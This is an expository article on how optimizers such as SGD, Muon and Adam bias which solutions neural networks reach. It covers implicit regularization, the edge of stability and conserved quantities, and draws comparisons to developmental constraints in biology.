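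Their clearest experiment used a network with seven input sources and seven output channels, connected through a shared layer. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn each number into a particular output. The researchers trained it on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the other 35, while the network trained with simplified Muon memorized the 14 and did poorly on the rest. The loss cannot explain this difference. The network was small, however, and had no nonlinear operations.

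Whether SGD or Muon does better can depend on how prominent a shortcut is. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to images of digits, in a different position for each digit, so a network could classify them by the handwriting or by the pixel. A scanner's imprint on a medical image can provide a similar shortcut. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without it. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. SGD tends to learn the dominant feature first, which is an advantage if that feature is the reliable one. This helps reconcile SGD's better result with the faint pixel and Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that SGD relies on shortcuts.

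Batch size also needs controlling, as Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) found in *From Parallel to Sequential*. In their simplified model, Muon uses only the sign of the remaining error in each pattern. If two patterns have errors of 1 and 2, both signs are +1 and both patterns grow equally. Small batches add noise that sometimes reverses a sign, more often that of the smaller error. With a noise standard deviation of 10, the average signs are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the second pattern again receives twice the push. Small batches can therefore make the model learn strong patterns first again. But they do not always restore good generalization. Simplified Muon failed on the unseen combinations even though Dragutinović and colleagues trained it in batches.

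Researchers also disagree about which internal differences are desirable. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a network's internal representations use, by the same kind of calculation as the effective number of RNA shapes. Ruan and colleagues found an average of 6.9 for an image network trained with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. They take a high value as a sign of richer features that transfer well to new tasks. Pascanu and colleagues found a lower effective rank with Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW, and argue that compact representations reduce forgetting. A difference in effective rank therefore doesn't establish which network is better.

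### Language models after pretraining

Engineers usually pretrain a language model to predict words in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on a narrower task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether the pretraining loss determines how useful the model will be afterwards. They generated simplified text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, which was 3.196 in one case.

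A model trained with AdamW reached a loss of 3.204, and another, trained with an added objective designed to damage its later performance, reached 3.206. Researchers used the models' internal representations to identify part of a sentence's grammatical structure, and accuracy was 89.9 percent for the first model and 83.1 percent for the second. Accuracy was only 71.2 percent for a lookup table of the correct probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss.

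These results show that models with equal pretraining loss can have different abilities. But the second model was trained with an added objective, so it was not minimizing the same total loss. In a cleaner test, continuing ordinary training after the loss had levelled off raised accuracy on later tasks by 1.6 and 4.0 points on two kinds of generated text. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a drift towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. They measured the loss on new text, so the optimizer affected more than the gap between training and test performance.

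Later studies compared optimizers directly on real text. Ruan and colleagues pretrained models with Muon and Adam, giving both the same amount of training, tuning each optimizer separately and using three seeds. The Muon models were better at predicting text with typing errors and performed better after instruction fine-tuning. Because the researchers matched the amount of training and not the loss, some of this advantage could come from Muon lowering the loss faster. However, they proved that for a one-layer classifier, Muon gives a larger average margin than Adam at any given loss.

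In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 million to 600 million weights. They measured how well each model learned a new task and how much of its pretraining it forgot. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data AdamW gave better results after fine-tuning. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight in the smallest models and at 10 in the largest. The reversal also occurred when the researchers chose the pretraining settings for the best results after fine-tuning.

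This is a stronger result than a difference at equal loss, because the model with the lower loss is the worse one for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues consider Ruan and colleagues' results consistent with Muon's advantage at small data budgets. The two studies also used different measures, since Ruan and colleagues' fine-tuning test did not include forgetting.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how easily fine-tuning can disturb a model's predictions. A language model gives every possible next token a score. If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones score 4, 5 and 6, the correct token leads by 5 on average. If the wrong ones score 1, 5 and 9, the average lead is still 5, but a small disturbance could push the 9 above the 10. Dividing the average lead by the standard deviation of the wrong scores gives about 6.1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Muon had the higher ratio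 with little pretraining data, and AdamW had the higher ratio with a lot. The supporting theorem covers only a single step in a linear model, and it compares Muon with gradient descent instead of AdamW.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) report in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning worsens a model's performance and disrupts what it learned in pretraining. Restricting the size of the changes with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, narrowed the gap between the two optimizers. The final model therefore depends on the sequence of optimizers as well as on the losses they minimized.

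### Evidence that architecture and data matter more

One objection is that well-tuned optimizers often give similar results, and the architecture and data have larger effects. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support this. At a training loss of about 0.5, changing the exponent barely changed test loss, but changing which inputs carried useful information raised test accuracy from 52 to 97 percent. Peleg and Hein likewise attributed the effect of depth to the architecture, and Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling mostly reached the same functions.

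These comparisons depend on how much researchers change each factor. Zhang and colleagues' datasets differed in how much there was to learn, so no optimizer could have removed the gap between them. Their result shows that data can matter much more than rescaling, but not that it always does.

Other evidence suggests that differences between optimizers shrink with scale. Li and colleagues cite carefully tuned comparisons in which Muon's speed advantage over AdamW falls as models and datasets grow. In their own experiments, which held the amount of data per weight fixed, the gap in pretraining loss also narrowed as models grew. But when trained further on a new task, Muon's models forgot more than AdamW's for the same performance on that task, and this difference grew with model size.

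Optimizers that reach similar test accuracy can also differ widely in how often they produce confident mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained an image network with exponents from −0.4 to 0.3, and at the lower of two learning rates its test accuracy stayed between 77.1 and 78.7 percent. The share of test images with a loss above 5, which means the network gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent, rose from 1.8 to 8.5 percent. Training loss fell as the exponent rose, so this was not a comparison at equal loss.

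## When optimizer bias can be rewritten as a loss

In biology, the rarity of a form can count as a generative or a selective constraint, depending on how we describe the form, as with the extra neck ribs of human embryos. Optimizer bias raises a similar difficulty. If an optimizer favours some solutions over others that have equal loss, perhaps we could add a term to the loss that expresses the same preference, and say that training minimizes the new loss.

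In the model with two weights, we can rewrite the optimizer's bias exactly as a loss. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2). If we add a penalty on the squared weights and let it shrink towards zero, the minimum approaches the same point. But rewriting the bias is informative only if the penalty follows from a general rule. After any training run, we could invent a penalty that is lowest where the run ended, just as evolutionists could always invent another adaptive story.

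### The penalty hidden in finite steps

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived a general rule of this kind for gradient descent. They compared it with gradient flow, the smooth path that training would follow if its steps were infinitely small. A real step goes straight in the direction of the slope at its starting point, while the flow keeps adjusting as the slope changes. Over a time η, the flow moves the weights by approximately

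−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes from place to place. A step of gradient descent moves the weights by −η∇L only. For a flow to end where the step does, its velocity needs an extra −(η/2)H∇L, which cancels the second term. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the squared length of the gradient, the corrected flow is the gradient flow of a changed loss:

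L̃ = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Gradient descent therefore behaves approximately as if the loss penalized steep places. For example, if the loss is x²/2 and η is 0.1, one step takes x from 1 to 0.9. In the same time, the original flow reaches 0.9048 and the corrected flow reaches 0.9003. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same formula and extends the analysis to SGD, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the method to Adam.

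The size of this penalty depends on the baseline. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that if we compare gradient descent with the plain step −η∇L, the difference is zero. The penalty appears only when we compare gradient descent with gradient flow.

The added term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, which includes every exact minimum. All zero-loss solutions therefore still have equal loss under the changed loss, and the term can affect the outcome only by changing the path training takes. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) describes the effect as a bias towards paths with small gradients. The term also does not help training escape from a poor local minimum, because every local minimum of the original loss is also a local minimum of the changed loss.

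Barrett and Dherin's simplest example is a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If the weights are *u* and *v*, the input is 1 and the right answer is 1, the loss is (1 − uv)²/2, and every point with uv = 1 is a perfect solution. Let *r* be the remaining error, 1 − uv. One step changes *u* to u + ηrv and *v* to v + ηru, so

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²)

With infinitely small steps, u² − v² never changes, and a run from (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). With a learning rate of 0.4, u² − v² falls from 4 to about 3.06, and the run ends at about (1.83, 0.55). The larger learning rate leads to smaller weights in a flatter part of the loss, as Barrett and Dherin found. But all perfect solutions in this model compute the same function, so the bias affects only the weights.

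Barrett and Dherin also trained networks of six widths on MNIST with seven learning rates. Networks trained at higher learning rates tended to have smaller gradients and better test accuracy, both measured when each network's test accuracy peaked. When they added the penalty to the loss explicitly, the test accuracy of a larger image network rose by more than 12 percent.

Even where the formula is accurate, the implicit penalty grows in proportion to the learning rate and disappears as the steps become very small. A penalty that an engineer writes into the loss does not depend on the learning rate, so researchers can tell the two apart by changing the learning rate and keeping the loss fixed.

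### A bias that no norm describes

Some optimizer biases remain even with infinitely small steps, so the η/4 term cannot account for them. Many researchers hoped to describe these biases as minimizing a norm, a measure of size such as the square root of the sum of squares. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) doubted that any simple norm would be enough, and suggested that researchers might have to analyse the training dynamics in detail.

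Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that norms can fail completely to explain an optimizer's bias. Their task is to fill in a matrix whose top row is (*w*, 1) and whose bottom row is (1, 0), where *w* is unknown. The loss doesn't depend on *w*, so every value fits perfectly. Minimizing any norm would keep *w* within a limited range, and minimizing the most common norms would make it zero.

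The network forms its answer by multiplying two or more weight matrices. For a 2-by-2 matrix, the determinant is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. An exact solution has a determinant of −1. But under gradient flow, if the starting weights are balanced between the layers, the determinant never changes sign. If it starts positive, *w* must grow without limit as the loss approaches zero, and so must every norm of the matrix. For example, once the two known 1s are correct and the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, *w* must be above 100 to keep the determinant positive.

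Meanwhile, the matrix gets closer to rank one. Its effective rank is 2 when *w* is 0 and about 1.001 when *w* is 100. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that training tends to reduce rank rather than any norm.

Their theorem rules out the claim that gradient descent on a product of matrices always finds the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm, whichever norm we choose. The same holds for quasi-norms, which satisfy slightly weaker rules. The determinant has to start positive, as it does half the time under common random initializations. The proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two-layer networks with a particular starting point, but experiments with deeper networks showed the same growth in *w*. The theorem does not cover nonlinear networks or rule out penalties other than norms and quasi-norms, such as one on rank.

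### Penalties on convex problems

In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) considered a much wider range of penalties. They studied stochastic convex optimization, in which the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, so it has no separate valleys. SGD starts at zero, uses each of *T* examples once and returns the average of the weights along its path. The expected loss of these averaged weights on new examples provably exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to 1/√*T*. The choice of algorithm matters because other ways of minimizing the training loss can fail to generalize on such problems.

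One of their constructions has two weights, and its zero-loss solutions are the points (*t*, 1) with *t* at or above zero. The nearest to the start is (0, 1), but the slope of the loss moves gradient descent sideways as well as upwards, and with very small steps it ends at about (0.19, 1). A different convex loss, which is also zero at both points, leads gradient descent straight to (0, 1). If gradient descent always ended at the solution with the lowest value of some fixed penalty, these two points would have to tie for lowest. A strongly convex penalty, such as the sum of squares, rules out a tie because a solution between them would have a lower value.

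Dauber and colleagues extended this argument to three classes of penalty.

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| Any reasonable penalty that is the same for all problems | For each penalty, there is a problem where another solution has a lower penalty than SGD's and fits the training data at least as well |
| Strongly convex, and tailored to the problem | There is a problem where every such penalty fails in this way for at least about one training sample in ten |
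| Any reasonable penalty tailored to the problem | There is a problem where, for at least one sample in ten, the solutions that do as well as SGD's on both loss and penalty are too varied to guarantee generalization |

The last result allows for a penalty that describes SGD's preference, but to explain why SGD generalizes, we would also need to know more about the problem. The results for tailored penalties require the number of weights to be at least some fixed fraction of the number of examples. With far fewer weights, keeping them within a bounded region is enough to guarantee generalization, and Dauber and colleagues leave open whether a strongly convex penalty could describe SGD in that case.

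This does not contradict Barrett and Dherin, because the penalties in the table may depend on the problem but not on the training sample, whereas their η/4 term contains the gradient of the loss on that sample.

### Why some minima repel training

Near a minimum with curvature *a*, the loss is approximately ax²/2, where *x* is the distance from the minimum. The slope is *ax*, so one step of gradient descent changes *x* to

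x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 10, the factor is 0, and one step lands on the minimum. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step jumps over the minimum and ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side. A run that starts 0.001 from the minimum would be more than 3 away after 20 steps, if the loss kept the same shape. Training moves away from the minimum whenever the curvature *a* is greater than 2/η, which is 20 here, even if the loss at the minimum is zero.

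Barrett and Dherin's changed loss does not reproduce this divergence. For a curvature of 25, its flow would shrink the distance to about 0.4 percent of its original value in the time of one step, whereas gradient descent diverges. Their formula is a good approximation only when the steps are small enough.

In a network, the curvature of the loss differs between directions, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In the model with weights *u* and *v*, the sharpness of a perfect solution is u² + v². With a learning rate of 0.4, the limit on sharpness, 2/η, is 5. Training can settle at (1.83, 0.55), where the sharpness is about 3.7, but not at (3, 1/3), where it is about 9.1.

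Wu, Ma and E (2018) tested this limit in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* by training networks on 1,000 images until the loss was below 0.0001. The table gives the average sharpness of the solutions gradient descent found.

| Learning rate | Limit (2/η) | Sharpness, Fashion-MNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
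| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | Training diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Training diverged |

Stability explains why no solution is above the limit, but not why most are so close to it. The flat solutions found with high learning rates would also have been stable at low ones, but runs at low rates did not find them. Wu and colleagues suggest that sharp minima may be more numerous.

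SGD has a stricter stability condition because it uses only part of the data at each step. In one of their examples, a model has two training examples and two minima, and the average curvature is 2 at both minima. At one minimum, each example has a curvature of 2. At the other, the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. With a learning rate of 0.7, gradient descent multiplies the error by −0.4 at either minimum, so both are stable. When SGD picks one example at a time, it multiplies the error at the uneven minimum by either 0.86 or −1.66. One step on each example makes the error about 1.4 times as large, so SGD moves away and settles at the even minimum. Large batches reduce this effect by averaging over more examples.

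*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that a minimum can be stable for SGD only if the curvatures in all directions add up to at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For gradient descent, only the largest curvature has to be below this limit. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so a minimum with a curvature of 1 in each of 100 directions is stable for gradient descent but not for SGD.

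Wu and colleagues also changed the optimizer after training. They started from a Fashion-MNIST solution that gradient descent had found with a learning rate of 0.1. When they continued training with batches of one or four images, or raised the learning rate to 0.3 or 0.5, the weights moved away from that solution, as they had predicted. The loss function and starting weights were the same in each run, so the change in the optimizer must have made the solution unstable. Test accuracy changed little, rising from 80.0 to 80.7 percent for batches of one image.

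### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness throughout training and found that it tends to keep rising as long as training is stable. With very small steps, the sharpness of one image network rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. With practical learning rates, it rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling in the long run. They called this regime the edge of stability.

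In one experiment, they trained a network with a sharpness limit of 200 until it reached the edge of stability, then lowered the learning rate so that the limit became 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when training returned to that edge. The higher learning rate had evidently kept the sharpness from rising further.

The pattern has exceptions. With the cross-entropy loss common in classification, sharpness usually falls near the end of training. Sharpness also rises less in wide networks and on easy tasks. With SGD, it does not level off at a fixed value. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that lower sharpness improves generalization.

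It is less obvious why training at the edge of stability does not diverge. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain this by averaging over the oscillations. Suppose the weights are bouncing from side to side across a valley, at a distance *x* from its centre. The gradient there contains a sideways part, which reverses with each bounce and averages out. It also contains the term (x²/2)∇S, where *S* is the sharpness. This term has the same sign on both sides, so it keeps pushing the weights towards lower sharpness. On average, the weights move in the direction

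−(∇L + (σ²/2)∇S)

where σ² is the average of *x*². This looks like training on a loss with a penalty on sharpness, but the strength of the penalty is not fixed in advance. While sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero. When it reaches 2/η, σ² takes whatever value is needed to stop it from rising further. The average path is the same as if training followed the original loss but removed the part of each movement that would take the sharpness past the limit. Gradient descent therefore has no general preference for flat solutions in this account. If the limit is 200, nothing pushes a network with a sharpness of 150 towards a flatter solution.

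The derivation is informal, but the predicted path stayed close to gradient descent's path in several kinds of network, while gradient flow drifted away. Cohen and colleagues also tested Barrett and Dherin's corrected flow. It was slightly more accurate than ordinary gradient flow while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

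They also question whether experiments that add an explicit gradient penalty support Barrett and Dherin's theory. Adding the penalty lowers the sharpness at which training becomes unstable. In one network with a learning rate of 0.01, a penalty meant to imitate a learning rate of 0.04 kept the sharpness at about 78 instead of 200. This lower limit could therefore explain the better test accuracy that others have reported with such penalties.

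The central-flow theory covers training on all the data at once, and extending it to SGD is an open problem. It is less accurate at high learning rates and sometimes with the cross-entropy loss. Other researchers have sought exact results in simpler settings. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved for a simple function why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Recent theoretical work includes *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) and *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), which uses an exactly solvable model.

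### A comparison with internal selection

Internal selection removes organisms whose parts do not work together. Similarly, training cannot stay at an unstable minimum because its curvature is too high for the step size, even though the minimum has zero loss and so meets the external criterion perfectly.

The comparison suggests that we can find out why training never ends at a particular zero-loss solution by starting training very close to it. If the weights stay there, training ends elsewhere because it seldom reaches the solution, as with a generative constraint. If they move away, training cannot remain at the solution, as with a selective constraint. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, flat minima were stable at low learning rates, but training did not reach them. The sharp solution from which the researchers started became unstable when they raised the learning rate.

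But a training run has no population, so when a minimum is unstable, the same set of weights moves somewhere else. At the edge of stability, training may turn away from sharp regions long before it nears a sharp minimum. The sharp minimum then never arises in the run, so its absence is more like a bias in production than the death of an embryo.

Arthur expected internal selection to stay roughly constant across environments, but an engineer can make an unstable minimum stable just by lowering the learning rate. This breaks the comparison if we treat the learning rate as part of the environment, but not if we treat it as part of development.

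Finally, internal selection acts on the phenotype, whereas a solution's stability depends on its weights. In the model with weights *u* and *v*, the solutions (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) compute the same function, but only (1, 1) is stable at a learning rate of 0.4. If the function is the phenotype, instability can eliminate one of two genotypes with the same phenotype, which internal selection cannot do.

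## Limits, local biases and form without performance in trained networks

Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate, even if the loss there is zero. This limit is absolute but local, since a lower learning rate removes it. When a form is missing, biologists usually have to guess whether development prohibits it or just seldom produces it, but for some networks we can prove whether training prohibits a solution or just seldom reaches it.

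### Restriction biases and preference biases

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in machine learning as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training examples. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), he also proved that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorize. Suppose a task has seven yes-or-no inputs, which make 128 possible cases, and the learner knows the right answers to 100 of them. Of all the functions that fit these answers, half output yes for each of the other 28 cases, so the learner needs a bias to choose between yes and no. The bias may come from the optimizer, the architecture or a penalty in the loss.

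Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) distinguishes restriction biases, which exclude some solutions, from preference biases, which rank solutions without excluding any. A model that can only represent straight lines has a restriction bias, while a program that can represent any yes-or-no rule but tries short rules before long ones has a preference bias. Biologists make the same distinction between absolute limits and biases. Mitchell generally recommends preference biases, because a restriction may exclude the right answer.

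Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes a similar case for "soft inductive biases". One of his examples is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each coefficient that rises steeply with the power of *x*. Suppose the training points are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both *x* and *x*³ fit perfectly. If the penalty is 10 times the squared coefficient of *x* plus 1,000 times that of *x*³, the perfect fit with the lowest penalty using these two terms is about 0.99*x* + 0.01*x*³, almost a straight line. With a fourth point at (2, 8), the same model can switch to *x*³, while a model restricted to straight lines cannot fit all four points.

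Wilson supports the argument with an established theorem. Let P(h) be the weight we give to solution *h* before seeing any data, with all the weights adding up to 1. With *n* training examples and confidence 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the expected error exceeds the training error by at most 6 percentage points if P(h) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and at most 19 if it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The formula does not include the number of possible solutions. Excluding solutions that together hold half the probability would double P(h) for the rest, but lower ln(1/P(h)) by only 0.7.

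*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes the same view of language models, arguing that their hard limits matter less than their soft constraints. In an experiment it cites, every artificial "impossible" variant of English was harder for models to learn than English itself. This added difficulty is evidence of a bias rather than a hard limit.

Wilson also accepts the volume hypothesis and concludes that the optimizer's bias is not necessary for good generalization. He relies partly on the guess-and-check results of Chiang and colleagues, which Peleg and Hein later challenged. Even if he is right, the optimizer may still affect how well a network generalizes and which good solution it finds.

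### Solutions that gradient descent cannot reach

An optimizer can impose its own restriction even if the architecture excludes nothing. *Fit without fear* (2021) explains that in a linear model whose weights start at zero, gradient descent never leaves the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all weighted sums of those inputs. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the span has at most 100 dimensions, so there are at least 900 dimensions in which training cannot move the weights.

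Suppose a corner pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. The slope for its weight is always zero, so the weight never changes. If it starts at 0.7, the trained model will add 0.7 times the pixel's brightness to its answer for any new image with a light corner, although no training example supports this. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) states the general rule that gradient descent does not change the part of the starting weights outside the span of the training inputs.

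A small penalty on the squared weights gradually erases this leftover part, so training ends close to the smallest perfect solution from any start, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows. If the weights start at zero, they stay within the span even with the penalty. Changing the optimizer can remove this limit, and in the two-weight model sign descent did leave the span.

Another exact limit concerns hidden units with identical weights. Consider a network that computes a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x), where σ is a nonlinear operation. For a single example, the slopes of the loss with respect to *w*₁ and *w*₂ are proportional to

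a₁σ′(w₁x)x  and  a₂σ′(w₂x)x

If two units have the same incoming weights (w₁ = w₂) and the same outgoing weights (a₁ = a₂), the slopes of the loss for w₁ and w₂ are equal, and so are those for a₁ and a₂. The two units then receive the same update and remain identical. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) proves that the outgoing weights have to match as well as the incoming ones.

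The noise from small batches never separates the units, because the slopes match on every example and therefore on every batch. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Stochastic Collapse* for SGD with any learning rate and batch size. Only noise that affects the units differently can separate them. 1cademy's *Dropout Regularization for Symmetry Breaking* gives the example of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

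Engineers normally start units with different random weights, so this limit matters mainly because SGD sometimes pulls units together. Suppose half of the batches multiply the distance between two units by 1.5 and the other half multiply it by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so training on all the data at once would move them apart. But two batches, one of each kind, multiply the distance by 0.9, so a typical run shrinks it to about 0.5 percent of the original in 100 steps. Noise from the batches can thus hold SGD at a point from which the training loss could still fall. Chen, Kunin and colleagues found redundant and vanished units in trained networks, and their theory predicts a stronger pull with higher learning rates and smaller batches. In practice, this bias towards identical units matters more than the absolute limit on separating them.

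### Quantities that training conserves

In the earlier model that multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*, u² − v² stays constant if the steps are infinitely small. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, trace such constants to symmetries of the architecture, which are changes to the weights that do not affect the loss. For example, multiplying *u* by 1.01 and dividing *v* by 1.01 leaves the product the same. The loss is level in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it:

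u × ∂L/∂u − v × ∂L/∂v = 0

With infinitely small steps, u² − v² changes at a rate of −2 times the left-hand side, which is zero, so u² − v² stays constant. Kunin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to three common parts of networks.

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the loss the same | Constant with infinitely small steps | Effect of finite steps | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
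| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Adding the same number to all the weights from one input | Sum of those weights | None | Moves towards zero |
| Batch normalization, which rescales a unit's input to a standard spread | Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive number | Their squared length | Grows | Shrinks |
| ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero | Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by it | Squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing ones | Grows or shrinks | Moves towards zero |

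Finite gradient steps lengthen the weights that feed into batch normalization, because the gradient is at right angles to them. If the weights have length 1 and a step has length 0.1, Pythagoras' theorem gives a new length of √1.01, or about 1.005. Weight decay shortens the weights slightly at every step. When the two effects balance, the length stays steady but the direction keeps turning, by about 0.26 degrees per step with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001.

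Kunin and colleagues tested their formulas on VGG-16, a large image network in which they can describe 12,751 such combinations of weights. The predictions matched the measurements almost perfectly. However, only the softmax sums can be predicted from the start, because the other formulas require the gradients that arise during training.

At the edge of stability, where the weights oscillate, the constants can change a great deal. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) shows that in the model with *u* and *v*, the oscillations push u² − v² towards zero, but may stop before u² − v² reaches it. With a learning rate of 0.4 and a right answer of 1, training can settle only where u² − v² lies between about −4.6 and 4.6.

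These constants are also local to particular architectures. In *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) looked for every quantity that stays constant during training, whatever the data. They found none in a network with one hidden layer and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but many in attention, which language models use to relate the words of a text to one another. Attention compares words using two sets of weights, called queries and keys, which play a role like that of *u* and *v*. If each set projects words to 64 numbers, up to 2,080 quantities stay constant. A common method of encoding word order, which rotates these numbers in pairs, reduces the 2,080 to 32. The proofs cover single components and do not yet extend to layer normalization or whole stacks of layers.

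The constants depend on the optimizer too. If *u* and *v* are both positive, sign descent changes them by equal amounts, so it conserves u − v instead of u² − v².

### Limits as general as physical law

The law of the lever holds for every lever, and the relation between symmetries and gradients is equally general. If a smooth change to the weights leaves the loss the same, the gradient is perpendicular to that change, in any network and on any data. Which symmetries a network has is a local matter, as is whether an animal has bones that can serve as levers. The quantities that these symmetries conserve during training stay exactly constant only if the steps are infinitely small, and training on a computer takes finite steps.

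Mitchell's theorem is universal in another way, since it shows that every learner that does better than memorizing needs some bias but does not specify which. The specific limits on gradient descent all depend on the choice of architecture, starting weights or optimizer. Unlike the limits that mechanics imposes on animals, they can often be removed by changing a line of code.

### Whether the route matters

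To tell whether a training run's history affects its result, we need to know where the run would end if history did not matter. Bayesian learning provides this baseline by giving every setting of the weights a probability based on a starting distribution and on how well the setting fits the data. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, depends on loss and volume but not on the path training takes.

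*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two in a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs all six. If we draw the weights for each input as an arrow in a plane, the tips of the arrows form regular polygons in the main solutions. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, with a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.048.

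The hexagon fits better but needs more precise weights. A number called the local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of nearly equivalent weights shrinks as we demand a closer match to the solution's loss. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, so a tenfold stricter demand divides the volume by 10⁷ for the pentagon and by about 3 × 10⁸ for the hexagon. With *n* training examples, the posterior favours the solution with the lowest value of

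nL + λ ln n + c

where *L* is the loss and *c* is roughly constant. As *n* rises from 100 to 1,000, the weight on the loss increases tenfold, but ln n increases only by half. A small dataset therefore favours the pentagon and a large one the hexagon. Theory put the switch at about 600 examples, and samples from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

SGD did not make this switch. Chen, Lau and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. Many runs stayed near one polygon for a long time, then moved suddenly to another with a lower loss. Some went from a square to a pentagon, but none went from a pentagon to a hexagon, even in the runs from one set of starting points that lasted 225,000 steps. A region of high loss may separate the two shapes, or the move may just be very unlikely at each step.

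This shows that history can matter, but it is not optimizer bias in the strict sense, because the hexagon has the lower loss. It is closer to a population stuck on a lower fitness peak. Chen, Lau and colleagues propose that every sudden transition in training corresponds to a switch in the posterior, though some such switches never occur in training. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. If they are right, loss and volume help explain which transitions training makes, but whether it makes them depends on the route it takes.

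Later work applies the same approach to larger models. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes how researchers treat the optimizer as an idealized Bayesian learner, predict the stages of learning, and look for them in real training. Transformers, the networks behind language models, learn in stages, but their starting point can still matter. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), networks trained with Adam split into two groups, one of which got stuck at a higher loss. The researchers identified the stuck runs by loss alone and excluded them from the main results because a Bayesian learner would eventually escape. They also started their Bayesian sampling from solutions that Adam had found. Agreement between Adam and the Bayesian sampling is therefore weaker evidence that the path taken in training does not matter.

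*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that a three-layer transformer had not reached the lowest possible loss after about ten million steps, even with as many weights as a six-layer one. That could be a limit of the architecture or of the search.

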